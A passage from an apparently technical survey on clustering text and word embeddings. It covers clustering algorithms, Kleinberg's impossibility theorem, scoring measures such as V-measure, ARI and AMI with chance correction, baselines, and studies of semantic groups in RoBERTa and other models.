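4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no vector changes group.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can increase J, so the procedure always stops, but it may stop at a poor division. With the uncorrected headline vectors and k = 2, if the starting centres are A and C, then B joins A and D joins C. These groups match the topics, and J is 4. But if the starting centres are A and B, then C joins A and D joins B, because each is 4 from one centre and 4.47 from the other. The centres move to (9, 0) and (11, 0), no vector changes group, and the procedure stops with J at 16. Two of the six possible pairs of starting vectors lead to this wrong grouping.

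The usual remedy is to run k-means several times from different starting points, as *Experimental study on short-text clustering using transformer-based semantic similarity measure* explains. The tester can then keep the run with the lowest J, which requires no labels. MTEB uses a faster version that adjusts the centres using 32 texts at a time, which adds another source of variation. Differences of about a point between scores from single runs therefore mean little. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius averaged ten runs.

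K-means assigns every vector to its nearest centre, so the boundary between two neighbouring groups is straight and halfway between their centres. The method suits compact, roughly round groups of similar width. It tends to cut long or very broad groups into pieces, even when no gap runs through them.

### Agglomerative and density-based clustering

Agglomerative clustering starts with each vector in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The result is a tree, which the tester cuts at a chosen number of groups or a chosen distance. The tester can define the distance between two groups in several ways. Single linkage uses their two closest members, so it can find long, winding groups but may also join separate ones through a chain of intermediate texts. Complete linkage uses their two most distant members, which tends to produce compact groups of similar width.

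Density-based clustering groups points that lie in crowded regions separated by emptier ones. In DBSCAN, the tester sets a radius and a minimum number of points. A point is a core point if at least that many points, including itself, lie within the radius. Core points within the radius of one another belong to the same group, and any other point within the radius of a core point joins that core point's group. The algorithm leaves out the remaining points as noise. The groups can have any shape.

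HDBSCAN extends this method to collections in which some groups are denser than others. It examines how groups form and break up as the radius changes and keeps those that persist over a wide range of radii. The tester sets the minimum group size but not the number of groups.

Even five points on a line can show how much the choice matters. With points at 0, 10, 21, 33 and 50, the methods give these results:

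| Method | Groups |
|---|---|
| K-means, best division into two | {0, 10, 21} and {33, 50} |
| Complete linkage, cut at two groups | {0, 10} and {21, 33, 50} |
| Single linkage, cut at two groups | {0, 10, 21, 33} and {50} |
| DBSCAN, radius 12, at least three points | {0, 10, 21, 33}, with 50 left out |

None of these answers is wrong. Complete linkage joins 50 to the pair at 21 and 33 because the resulting group is only 29 wide, whereas adding 0 and 10 to the pair would make a group 33 wide. Single linkage splits the points only at the largest gap, between 33 and 50.

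Density methods often struggle with embeddings of several hundred dimensions, because distances between points tend to be similar and dense regions are hard to tell from sparse ones. Pranjić, Koloski and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Graph Construction Enables Robust Spectral Clustering of Texts*, tried HDBSCAN on MTEB's clustering datasets and left out the results because they were so poor. They blame the large number of dimensions combined with using straight-line distance instead of cosine. The distance measure is unlikely to be the main cause, because they had rescaled the vectors to length 1, and straight-line distance then ranks pairs in the same order as cosine.

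DBSCAN did much better in the LayoutLM study. With average pooling it reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.69, close to the 0.71 of k-means, although only k-means was given the number of groups. One possible reason is that documents made from the same template form unusually tight clusters. Anyone who uses either density method should also report how many texts the method left out, since a high score on the rest may cover only the easy cases.

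### Choosing the number of groups

J cannot be used to choose k directly, because the lowest possible J falls as k grows and reaches zero when every text has its own group. One common approach is to plot J against k and look for the point where further groups stop helping much, though many plots show no clear bend. Another is the silhouette, which compares each text's average distance a to the rest of its own group with its average distance b to the nearest other group:

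s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Silhouette values near 1 indicate compact, well-separated groups, and negative values mean that texts are closer to another group than to their own. For the four headline vectors, the average silhouette is 0.53 for the division by topic and −0.19 for the division that k-means can get stuck in. A tester can also compute the average for several values of k and choose the k with the highest, again without labels. Like k-means, the silhouette is biased towards compact groups.

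Benchmarks usually avoid the problem by setting k to the number of labels, as MTEB does. This gives the algorithm information from the answers, which rules out many groupings that would have scored badly. The six headlines in the previous section, for example, had two topics, two countries and four events. With k = 2 the algorithm cannot return the four events, however clearly the embeddings separate them, and with k = 4 it cannot return the two topics.

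Setting the number of groups to the true number of categories is reasonable for comparing models, since it is done for all of them, but the scores will tend to overstate how well the groups would match the categories in a collection where that number is unknown. Repeating the test with half and twice as many groups gives an idea of how much the score depends on knowing the number. It may also show that the embeddings separate finer categories than the labels do.

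### Reducing the dimensions first

Many testers reduce embeddings to a few dimensions before grouping them, partly because density methods work better with fewer dimensions. BERTopic, a popular program for finding topics in texts, by default reduces embeddings to five dimensions with UMAP and then groups them with HDBSCAN. UMAP links each vector to its nearest neighbours and looks for an arrangement in fewer dimensions that keeps linked vectors close together and pushes others apart.

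UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than distances. It can make a loose group look as tight as a dense one, and the gap between two groups may be a poor measure of how different they were. Small groups can merge into larger ones. With few neighbours per vector, UMAP can also split an even spread of texts into separate clumps, which HDBSCAN then labels as groups. The result also depends on a random start, so a tester should repeat the reduction as well as the clustering.

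One way to check whether a clustering procedure invents groups is to shuffle the values in each dimension of the original vectors separately among the texts. This keeps the range of values in each dimension but destroys the relations between dimensions. If the same procedure still finds neat groups in the shuffled data, the groups in the real data may not reflect anything about the texts.

If UMAP had no access to the labels, a close match between the labels and the groups made after UMAP is evidence that the embeddings contained information about the labels. It does not show that the groups were as distinct in the original embedding space, because UMAP may have produced the gaps between them.

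Pranjić and colleagues' results indicate how much such a step can change the score. They compared ordinary k-means with spectral clustering on MiniLM embeddings. Spectral clustering also links each vector to its nearest neighbours, then derives a few new coordinates from the network of links and groups the texts by those. With eight neighbours per text, it raised the V-measure on Reddit posts from 55.5 to 65.1 but lowered it on 20 Newsgroups titles from 48.7 to 23.1. They attribute the drop to the network breaking into many unconnected pieces, each of which the algorithm has to place whole in a single group. Building the network so that it stays connected raised the score to 46.3. The embeddings were identical throughout, so a low score after reduction may be due to the reduction rather than the model.

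### Kleinberg's theorem

There is also a mathematical reason why no algorithm suits every purpose. In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg considered rules that take the distances between two or more points and divide the points into groups. He proved that no such rule can meet all three of these requirements:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all the distances by the same positive number leaves the groups unchanged.
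- Richness: every possible division of the points is the result for some set of distances.
- Consistency: the groups stay the same if points in the same group move closer together or stay put, and points in different groups move further apart or stay put.

To prove this, suppose a rule meets all three. By richness, there is some set of distances d for which the rule puts every point in its own group. Any other set of distances can be multiplied by a number large enough to make every distance at least as great as in d. Going from d to these enlarged distances only moves points in different groups further apart, so by consistency every point is still in its own group. By scale invariance, the same holds for the distances before the enlargement. The rule therefore puts every point in its own group whatever the distances are, which contradicts richness.

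Every clustering test violates at least one of the requirements. Fixing k violates richness because the rule can return only divisions into k groups. K-means can also violate consistency. A fixed distance threshold violates scale invariance, which causes problems when models differ in how crowded their vectors are. The news study in the previous section required a cosine of at least 0.7. The average pair of unrelated sentences would pass that threshold in the E5 model that Ren and colleagues measured, but would fall far short of it in MiniLM.

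The theorem forces a tester to choose which requirement to give up, but it does not single out a best algorithm or make clustering tests worthless. Fixing k is usually the easiest choice to defend when the number of categories in the reference labels is known.

### Rankings under different algorithms

Changing the algorithm could also change how models rank, though the order of three models stayed the same on the eleven clustering datasets in the original MTEB. Muennighoff and colleagues tested the models with k-means, and Pranjić and colleagues later tested them with their own version of spectral clustering. MPNet averaged 43.7 with k-means and about 42 with spectral clustering, the 6-layer MiniLM 42.4 and about 41, and the 12-layer MiniLM 41.8 and about 40.

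For complete linkage, the answer is less clear. *SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025), a broader benchmark of text similarity, applied it to the same eleven datasets with k set to the number of labels. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small had the highest V-measure, 48.3, followed by the larger text-embedding-3-large with 44.3, Voyage AI's voyage-3-large with 39.7, Cohere's embed-v4.0 with 39.6 and Google's gemini-embedding-001 with 38.7. *SAGE* did not run k-means, and none of these five models was in Muennighoff and colleagues' original comparison, so the two studies do not show whether the ranking changes.

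The choice of clustering algorithm might affect how the models rank. Google's Gemini embedding model came last under complete linkage, but it came slightly ahead of LG's own model in LG's comparison on the current clustering tasks, which MTEB scores with k-means. The datasets and rival models also differ, so the algorithm may not be the reason. Still, a change of order would not be surprising. Complete linkage measures the distance between two groups by their most distant members, so a few stray texts can prevent a merge. The same texts would have little effect on k-means, which uses averages.

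Checking this directly takes little extra computation. Producing the embeddings usually takes the most, and a tester can store them and run both algorithms on the same vectors. If two models swap ranks between the algorithms, the result supports a claim about how well each model suits a particular algorithm, but not that one has better embeddings overall.

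## Scoring the groups and judging the score

After grouping the texts, a tester scores how well the groups match the reference labels. Researchers use several scoring methods, which can rank the same two groupings differently. A score also means little unless the tester compares it with the scores from random grouping, grouping by shared vocabulary, and a much simpler model on the same texts.

### A worked example

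Suppose twelve sentences carry the labels A, B and C, four each, and an algorithm returns the groups AAAA, BBBC and BCCC. The table shows how many sentences with each label are in each group.

| Label | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Purity is the share of texts that carry the most common label in their group. With n_ij for the number of texts with label i in group j, and N for the total number of texts:

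purity = (1/N) Σ_j max_i n_ij

In the example this is (4 + 3 + 3)/12 = 0.833.

Other scores use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If p_i is the share of texts with label i, the entropy of the labels is:

H(L) = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

Three equally common labels have an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Knowing a sentence's group reduces this to 0 bits in the first group, where every sentence has the same label, and to 0.811 bits in each of the other two, where the labels split three to one. The average over the three groups, written H(L|G), is 0.541 bits. The mutual information I between groups and labels is the difference, 1.585 − 0.541 = 1.044 bits.

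Dividing the mutual information by the entropy of the labels gives homogeneity, h, and dividing it by the entropy of the groups gives completeness, c:

h = I / H(L)

c = I / H(G)

Homogeneity is 1 if every group contains only one label. Completeness is 1 if all the texts with the same label are in the same group. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, proposed combining them in a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

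V = 2hc / (h + c)

The groups in the example are the same size as the categories, so H(G) is also 1.585 bits, and homogeneity, completeness and V-measure are all 0.659. Some studies report the same number under the name normalised mutual information.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) looks at pairs of texts instead. Let S be the number of pairs that share both a group and a label, P_L the number that share a label, P_G the number that share a group, and T the number of all pairs:

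ARI = (S − E) / (M − E), where E = P_L P_G / T and M = (P_L + P_G) / 2

E is the value of S that random groups of the same sizes would produce on average. Twelve sentences form 66 pairs. Of these, 18 share a label, 18 share a group and 12 share both, so S is 12. E is 18 × 18/66 = 4.91 and M is 18, so the ARI is (12 − 4.91)/(18 − 4.91) = 0.542.

A simpler option is the accuracy that Stankevičius and Lukoševičius used, which pairs each group with one category. Rosenberg and Hirschberg object that scores based on such pairings ignore what happens to the texts that don't match their group's category. In one of their examples, each of three groups has five texts, three of them from the category paired with that group. Accuracy is 60% whether the other two texts in each group come from one category or two, but the V-measure is 0.39 in the first case and 0.14 in the second.

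### Correction for chance

Several scores are high when every sentence is in its own group, even though this grouping reveals nothing about the labels. The table compares it with the original grouping, a grouping that splits each label into two pure pairs, and a single group of all twelve sentences. The last column shows adjusted mutual information (AMI), explained below.

| Grouping | Purity | Homogeneity | Completeness | V-measure | ARI | AMI |
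|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAA, BBBC, BCCC | 0.833 | 0.659 | 0.659 | 0.659 | 0.542 | 0.567 |
| AA, AA, BB, BB, CC, CC | 1 | 1 | 0.613 | 0.760 | 0.421 | 0.593 |
| Twelve groups of one | 1 | 1 | 0.442 | 0.613 | 0 | 0 |
| One group of twelve | 0.333 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Groups of one are always pure, so purity is of little use unless the number of groups is fixed. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, point out that groups of one also get the highest possible mutual information (1.585 bits here), when a sensible score would be zero. Completeness lowers their V-measure, but only to 0.613, not far below the original grouping's 0.659. Pranjić and colleagues state that groups of one have a completeness of zero, which would make the V-measure zero too, but the table shows that this is wrong.

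The V-measure can score a useless grouping above a useful one. Reichart and Rappoport (2009), in *The NVI Clustering Evaluation Measure*, imagined 100 items in ten categories of ten. One solution had ten groups, each with seven items from one category and one item from each of three other categories. All 30 people they asked preferred this to 100 groups of one, but its V-measure was 0.587, compared with 0.667 for the groups of one. The ARI ranks the two solutions in the same order as the 30 people did, with 0.41 for the ten groups and 0 for the groups of one.

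This happens because random groups match the labels to some extent by chance, and smaller groups match them more. The next table shows the average scores when the twelve sentences are split at random into groups of equal size.

| Number of groups | Average V-measure | Average ARI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0 |

A V-measure of 0.41 would therefore be a modest success with three groups and no better than chance with six. Larger collections have the same problem if they have many categories. When 1,000 texts in equal-sized categories are split at random into the same number of equal-sized groups, the average V-measure is about 0.02 with ten categories and 0.51 with 100. *Adjustment for chance in clustering performance evaluation*, a guide from the software library scikit-learn, demonstrates the effect with random labels.

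V-measure is always between 0 and 1, but the score that chance alone produces depends on the number of categories and groups. Rosenberg and Hirschberg nevertheless wrote that V-measures can be compared whatever those numbers are. The effect of chance matters less when every model is tested on the same texts with the same k, as in MTEB, because chance adds about the same amount to each score. It matters a great deal when k-means with 20 groups is compared with a density method that returns 300, or when someone concludes from two V-measures that one dataset is easier than another.

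The remedy is to subtract the score expected by chance and rescale the rest, a general form that *Normalised clustering accuracy* (2022) sets out:

adjusted score = (score − expected score) / (maximum score − expected score)

The result is 1 for a perfect match and 0 on average for random groups. It can be negative, as it was for the country labels of the six headlines. The ARI applies this correction to a count of pairs. Many other scores are based on pairs, but *Generalization of Clustering Agreements and Distances for Overlapping Clusters and Network Communities* (2014) notes that they become similar or even equivalent once corrected, so the choice between them matters less than whether to correct.

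AMI applies the same correction to mutual information. In the worked example, random groups of four share 0.337 bits with the labels on average, and AMI counts only the information above that level. With groups of one, shuffling doesn't change the mutual information, so the expected and observed values are equal and AMI is 0.

The two corrected scores can still rank groupings differently. The original grouping has a higher ARI than the six pure pairs but a slightly lower AMI. Neither ranking is wrong; they differ because splitting a category lowers the ARI more in this case. Large categories also have much more influence on the ARI, because it is calculated from pairs of texts, and 100 texts form 4,950 pairs while ten form only 45. AMI is often the better choice when small categories matter.

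*FastAMI* (2023) reports that AMI remains somewhat biased towards larger numbers of groups when several groupings are compared with one fixed reference, as they are in a clustering test. Jerdee and colleagues object that AMI's model of chance gives most weight to groupings very different from those that real algorithms produce. They prefer a "reduced" mutual information, which subtracts the information needed to describe how the groups and labels overlap.

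In their own tests, on artificial networks with known communities, the two corrections gave fairly similar results, but the uncorrected score differed. It often ranked an algorithm first even though that algorithm found far too many communities, and it indicated structure in networks where the corrected scores showed that every method had failed. The same could happen with text embeddings, because the scores use only the counts of groups and labels. A tester can report the V-measure for comparison with published benchmarks, but should also give the ARI or AMI and the numbers of texts, categories and groups.

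### Silhouette scores without labels

The silhouette, introduced in the previous section as a way to choose k, is also a common measure of clustering quality when a collection has no labels. It measures how compact and well separated the groups are, but not what the texts in a group have in common.

Suppose two short texts have the vectors (0, 0) and (0, 1), and two long texts have (5, 0) and (5, 1). The first number reflects length and the second reflects topic, with 0 for sport and 1 for politics. Grouping by length gives an average silhouette of 0.80, and grouping by topic gives −0.39. The second number identifies the topic exactly but contributes little to the distances between texts. Fan and colleagues' bill summaries and tweets are a real example of this.

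A positive silhouette also does not show that the data contains separate groups. Splitting six evenly spaced points on a line down the middle gives an average silhouette of 0.51. The four headlines in the previous section formed two distinct pairs, yet they scored only 0.53 when divided by topic. Comparing the silhouette with one from the same procedure on shuffled vectors, as described in that section, helps to catch such cases.

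Silhouette scores are also hard to compare between models, because they depend on the number of dimensions and on how the tester processed the vectors. A silhouette computed after UMAP measures how well the groups separate in UMAP's output, not in the original embedding space. High silhouettes help identify groups worth reading, but a person still has to read them to judge whether their members are related in meaning.

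### Baselines

Even a corrected score shows only that the groups match the labels better than chance. Four comparisons help to narrow down why.

| Comparison | What it has in common with the real test | What a clearly better real score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The groups and the category sizes | The groups are related to the labels in some way |
| Untrained encoder | The network design, tokens and pooling | Training contributed to the match |
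| TF-IDF vectors | The words in each text | The embeddings capture more than shared vocabulary |
| Static word vectors | The words and their general similarities | Context, or better training, contributed |

For the first comparison, the tester keeps the groups fixed and reassigns the labels at random many times. In the worked example, there are 34,650 ways to distribute the labels, and 294 of them match the groups at least as well as the real labels do, so a match this good would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. For larger collections, a few thousand random shuffles are enough. Grindrod and Grindrod similarly compared word groups with random draws of words.

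Shuffling the labels can make a result look more certain than it is if the texts are not independent. Ten posts from one discussion thread will probably share both a group and a label, so it is safer to shuffle whole threads. If the tester used the labels to choose the layer or the pooling rule, that choice has to be repeated for each shuffle. In a collection of 50,000 texts, even a trivial match between groups and labels will score higher than every shuffle, so the size of the score still matters.

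An untrained encoder is the same network with random weights. It has learned nothing about language, but it may still give similar vectors to texts that share many tokens. The difference between the trained and untrained scores roughly measures what training added. Because one set of random weights may be unusually good or bad, the tester should try several.

TF-IDF vectors are a harder baseline for embeddings to beat, because a text's vocabulary often reveals its topic. In the studies already described, vectors that detect only shared words matched or beat embeddings on some texts and did far worse on others. Simple word-overlap measures also beat embedding models on one of the tests in *SAGE*.

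Averaged static vectors add information about which words are similar, but not about context. On MTEB's original English clustering tasks, Muennighoff and colleagues measured an average V-measure of 27.7 for GloVe and 26.6 for Komninos, two sets of static word vectors, on a scale of 0 to 100. BERT scored only slightly higher, at 30.1, while MPNet scored much higher, at 43.7. MPNet's advantage cannot all be credited to context, because the models also differ in size and training data. A cleaner comparison is between the average of a single transformer's static embeddings and the average of its contextual ones.

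The baselines need the same preprocessing as the model under test. If a tester rescales and reweights the model's embeddings but not the baseline's, part of the difference in scores will come from the preprocessing.

The maximum score of 1 is often an unrealistic target because the labels are imperfect. The HUME benchmark measures how well people do on embedding tasks, and their scores are a more useful upper reference.

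### Length, style and names

A feature other than meaning can also produce a good score if it correlates with the labels. If 100 long texts include 80 about law and 20 about sport, and 100 short texts have the reverse proportions, an algorithm that separates the texts only by length gets an ARI of 0.36 against the topic labels. The ARI drops to 0 when it is computed separately for the long and short texts, because each set lies in a single group.

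The same check works for any feature the tester can record. For example, the tester can score the groups against bands of text length, or against the sources of the texts, to see whether the groups match either of these more closely than they match the topic. Scoring within each band then shows how much of the match with the topic remains. If nearly all the texts in a band have the same topic label, this check has little power and the tester needs a better-balanced collection.

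Document length can also affect how difficult a test is. Pranjić and colleagues found a weak negative correlation (−0.21) between the number of characters in a document and the V-measure. One possible reason is that the 12-layer MiniLM model they used reads only the first 256 tokens of a text. But the collections behind this correlation also differ in many other ways, such as the number and breadth of their categories.

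Style is harder to remove. In a demonstration on 20 Newsgroups, Pranjić and colleagues followed the recommended practice of deleting headers, signatures and quoted replies. Someone who posts regularly to one newsgroup leaves the same signature each time, so the posts could be grouped by signature rather than by content. When the markers are less obvious, a tester can rewrite the texts in a uniform style and repeat the clustering, though rewriting may also change the content.

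To check whether the groups depend on names, the tester can replace every person, place and organisation with a general word such as "person" or "city" and embed the texts again. A fall in the score indicates that the groups depended partly on names. Deleting any information may lower the score, so for a fair comparison the tester also replaces the same number of other nouns. Whether relying on names is a fault depends on the labels. Reports on a particular election are hard to identify without names, but removing names should not disrupt a grouping by type of event.

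### Uncertainty

Scores vary with the starting point of the clustering algorithm and the choice of texts and datasets. Running k-means from different starting points measures only the variation due to the starting point. Pranjić and colleagues similarly ran their version of spectral clustering, which depends on the order of the texts, on ten random orders. The standard deviation of the V-measure was mostly below 1 point, ranging from 0.14 to 1.53 depending on the dataset and the number of neighbours.

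Small differences between models are often uninformative. Romero, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond instruction-conditioning, MoTE*, compared two ways of specialising an embedding model for different tasks. The original model averaged 42.95 on the clustering tasks. Adding instructions to the text raised this average by 0.14, while giving each task its own part of the network instead lowered it by 0.06. Averaging over 11 datasets removes some of the random variation, but with differences this small, researchers would need to repeat the training and clustering to tell whether one method is better.

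To measure how much the score depends on the texts, the tester can draw many random subsets, then cluster and score each one. The usual statistical method, the bootstrap, draws texts with replacement, so some texts appear several times. Identical copies nearly always land in the same group and share a label, which inflates the score. Drawing without replacement avoids this problem, but the spread of the scores then depends on the size of the subsets. For a score that behaves like an average, scores from subsets of half the texts vary about as much as scores from new collections of the full size would. Scores from subsets of 80% vary only half as much, which would make the result look too certain.

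Two models should be compared on the same subsets. If one scores 41, 44 and 47 on three subsets and the other scores 42, 45 and 48, their ranges overlap almost completely, but the second is ahead by 1 point on every subset. The spread of the differences, rather than the spread of each model's scores, matters for deciding which model is better.

*MMTEB* uses repeated sampling mainly to save computation. The original MTEB clustered several fixed sets of texts and had to embed every text in them. Enevoldsen and colleagues instead embed a sample of the texts, usually 4%, that keeps the proportions of the categories. They then draw ten sets from this sample, run k-means on each and average the V-measures. A text can appear in more than one set but needs embedding only once.

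In a test with 13 models on nine English clustering tasks, the shortcut was 16 times faster on average, with gains from 5 to 31.5 times. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, averaged 0.96 between the old and new procedures' rankings of the models. It ranged from 0.91 for Stack Exchange titles to 1.00 for 20 Newsgroups. When the rankings took the statistical significance of the scores into account, the average was 0.92, and the lowest value was 0.74, for the longer Reddit texts.

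These correlations show that the shortcut preserves the broad ranking, but neighbouring models could still swap places. If 13 models formed six neighbouring pairs and every pair swapped, the correlation would still be 0.97. The spread over the ten sets also doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing the small sample they all come from. Chance affects the V-measure more in smaller sets, so scores from the new procedure should not be compared directly with scores from the old one.

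A claim that one model is generally better at clustering also has to hold across datasets. Pranjić and colleagues ranked five models on each task and tested whether their average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. The three larger models, including MPNet, ranked significantly higher than the two MiniLM models, where a difference of 0.65 in average rank counted as significant.

That threshold is probably too lenient. It is calculated as if each model had 88 independent results, but the results came from only 11 datasets, each clustered with eight different numbers of neighbours. Eight results on the same texts tend to agree, so they provide much less evidence than results on eight separate datasets. With 11 independent results, the threshold would be 1.84 places. Even that may be too lenient, because ten of the 11 datasets form five pairs, each from a single source, with titles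 alone in one dataset and longer texts in the other.

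## What clusters of words have shown

Early clustering tests of words used lists such as AP and BM, in which every word has one taxonomic category. Researchers run k-means with as many clusters as there are categories and measure the purity of the clusters. Li and colleagues ran this test on older and newer vectors and averaged the results over ten runs of k-means.

| Vectors | Purity on BM (%) | Purity on AP (%) |
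|---|---|---|
| Word2Sense | 25.5 | 16.6 |
| Word2vec | 46.7 | 32.4 |
| GloVe | 57.3 | 44.9 |
| BERT, averaged over sentences | 61.3 | 48.2 |
| BERT with extra training, averaged over sentences | 77.4 | 57.9 |

To make the BERT vectors, the researchers collected sentences that mention a word, hid the word, and averaged the vectors that BERT computed in its place. The extra training moved the vectors from different sentences closer together when those sentences expressed the same property, such as living underwater.

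Word2Sense did little better than chance on AP, where random groups of equal size would have a purity of about 15%.

Li and colleagues also trained linear probes to recognise the categories. The probes did slightly better with word2vec than with GloVe on both lists, even though word2vec's clusters were more than ten points less pure. Word2vec's vectors apparently contain at least as much information about the categories as GloVe's, but the distances between them reflect that information less.

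These lists contain only words that someone had already assigned to a category. They can be used to test whether an embedding space separates categories such as birds and tools, but finding out what else organises the space requires testing a model's whole vocabulary.

### The whole vocabulary of RoBERTa

Grindrod and Grindrod wanted to know whether RoBERTa-base's static embeddings already carry semantic information or are only placeholders to which the network adds meaning from context. They used k-means to sort all 50,265 embeddings into 200 groups, which ranged in size from one token to 1,524. They set aside 74 groups, mostly groups of word parts and symbols or very small groups devoted to particular words. Of the other 126, they listed 67 as clear examples of groups united by meaning. The table shows six of these.

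| Description | Words near the centre of the group |
|---|---|
| Body parts | legs, knee, neck |
| Medical terms | medication, chemicals, bacteria |
| Smell | smelled, scent, aroma |
| Division | split, separated, divide |
| Informal discourse | yeah, Okay, Oh |
| Colours and flavours | orange, chocolate, purple |

The body parts are a taxonomic group and the medical terms are a thematic one, so the static embeddings reflect both kinds of relation. The smell group is particularly good evidence of semantic information. It mixes nouns with verbs, and "scent" and "aroma" are spelled nothing like "smell", so neither grammar nor spelling explains the grouping.

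The figure of 67 depends on judgement, because Grindrod and Grindrod wrote the descriptions after reading the words. Their list includes a group of comparative adjectives and another containing "The", "And" and "But", and many linguists would call these groups grammatical. It also has two groups described as colours and flavours, one with capitalised words and one without, and two groups of words for negative events that are split the same way. Capitalisation evidently separates words that mean the same thing, and a test against semantic labels would count these splits as errors.

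### Comparing the groups with people's ratings

For a more objective test, Grindrod and Grindrod used published ratings of five attributes. Valence is how pleasant a word is. Concreteness is how far it refers to something perceptible; "bicycle" is rated 4.89 and "justice" 1.45. Iconicity is how much a word's form resembles its meaning, as in "boom". The other two are how taboo a word is and the age at which people learn it. RoBERTa has separate tokens for "dog", "Dog" and "DOG", so they gave each rating to only one of them to avoid inflating the results.

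They divided each scale into whole-number bands and compared the words in each group with all the rated words in the vocabulary. Group 172, which includes "horrible" and "disgusting", has 340 words with a valence rating.

| Valence band | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in group 172 | 4 | 117 | 149 | 52 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average for 340 random words | 2 | 22 | 38 | 68 | 117 | 68 | 23 | 1 |

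Bands 1 to 3 hold 79% of the group but only 18% of the rated vocabulary. If p_j is the share of the rated vocabulary in band j, the probability that m random words would produce exactly the counts C_1 to C_8 is:

P = m! / (C_1! × … × C_8!) × p_1^C_1 × … × p_8^C_8

For group 172, the natural logarithm of P is −354.667. Any exact set of counts is improbable, so Grindrod and Grindrod calculated the same quantity for 100,000 random sets of 340 words as a comparison. A typical random set has a value of about −19, and the lowest of 100,000 would be around −35, so chance cannot explain the unpleasantness of group 172.

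They repeated the test for every group and attribute, and counted a group as sensitive to an attribute if its score fell below the range of the random sets' scores. They put the probability of this happening by chance at less than 0.00005.

| Attribute | Rated tokens | Sensitive groups | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | 12,334 | 60 | Differs between parts of speech |
| Age of acquisition | 10,574 | 36 | Correlates with word frequency; one group contains only word parts |
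| Valence | 8,751 | 27 | May reflect a related property |
| Iconicity | 8,909 | 9 | May reflect the number of syllables |
| Taboo | 1,085 | 6 | Two groups have only one rated token each |

Of the 200 groups, 73 were sensitive to at least one attribute, and none were sensitive to all five. Testing each group for each attribute took 1,000 tests, but the threshold was strict enough that chance would produce a false positive in only about one in 20 such studies.

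Grindrod and Grindrod attribute the two discounted taboo results to sampling error, but a single word should not be able to pass the test. Even if only one of the 1,085 rated tokens were in the highest band, about 90 of the 100,000 random draws would fall in that band. The procedure may therefore be unreliable for very small groups.

A group can be sensitive to an attribute without being about it, as with the medical terms described earlier. Other groups sensitive to taboo were about sex and gender and about violent events. Grindrod and Grindrod are most doubtful about iconicity, because none of the nine groups clearly consists of words that sound like what they mean.

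They argue that groups based only on grammar or word endings could not plausibly show such patterns. This argument is weak for concreteness, because adverbs such as "certainly" rarely refer to anything perceptible, so a purely grammatical group of adverbs could easily pass the test. Valence is better evidence, since grammar gives little reason for one group of adjectives to be unpleasant and another pleasant. A stricter test would compare each group with random words of the same part of speech.

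RoBERTa's static embeddings contain semantic information, but even valence is linked to only a few groups of words. Across the whole vocabulary, the normalised mutual information between group and valence was low, so for most words, knowing the group helps little in predicting how pleasant the word is.

Results from RoBERTa may not carry over to other models. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues, 2024) quotes an earlier finding that similarities between static embeddings are easy to interpret but that the geometry of the embeddings differs between model families. Contextual embeddings also differ between models. *Topics in Contextualised Attention Embeddings* (Talebpour, Garcia Seco de Herrera and Jameel, 2023) describes a study that grouped the vectors from the last three layers of several models. The groups from BERT and GPT-2 resembled the topics that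 a standard topic model finds from words that occur in the same documents, but the groups from RoBERTa did not, although its static embeddings form many thematic groups.

### Human categories in more than 40 models

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested many more models against categories from classic psychology experiments. Eleanor Rosch (1973, 1975) and Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978) asked people how well items fitted categories such as furniture, birds and clothing. The three studies supply 48, 552 and 449 items, for a total of 1,049. The paper counts 34 categories, but its figures for the separate studies add up to 36.

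Researchers took each word's static embedding, then placed the word in the neutral sentence "This is a [word]" and took its contextual embedding from every layer. They grouped each set of embeddings with k-means, using as many clusters as there were categories. The adjusted mutual information (AMI) between clusters and categories averaged about 0.45 for the static embeddings and 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large reached 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times its size. Word2vec and GloVe came close to the best scores of much newer models.

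Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores raises them somewhat. This probably helps large models more, because they have more layers to choose from, so it cannot explain BERT-large's success. In English, larger models did no better than smaller ones. They did better when Shani and colleagues translated the words into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, perhaps because small models see too little text in those languages.

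The average static score of 0.45 needs checking. The appendix table that is supposed to break the static scores down by dataset has no AMI above 0.29, and most values are below 0.1. The table may itself be wrong, because it also gives negative values for normalised mutual information, which cannot be negative.

Shani and colleagues suggest that encoders such as BERT, which process a text in both directions, represent categories better than decoders, which process it from left to right to generate text. They tried to rule out differences in training data by comparing four model families trained on similar data, and T5's encoder still did better. But T5 was the only family with an encoder, so the comparison is weak evidence about encoders in general.

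The way the models split words could also contribute. BERT splits each item into 1.65 tokens on average and Llama into 2.19. In a decoder such as Llama, the vector for a word's first token cannot reflect the tokens that follow, yet it counts equally in the average. Shani and colleagues found no correlation between the number of tokens and their results, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out for words with several tokens.

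### Typical and untypical members

People consider some members of a category more typical than others, for example a robin more typical of birds than a penguin. To test whether embeddings reflect this, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine between the embeddings of each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated the cosines with people's typicality ratings. The table shows some of the correlations.

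| Vectors | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
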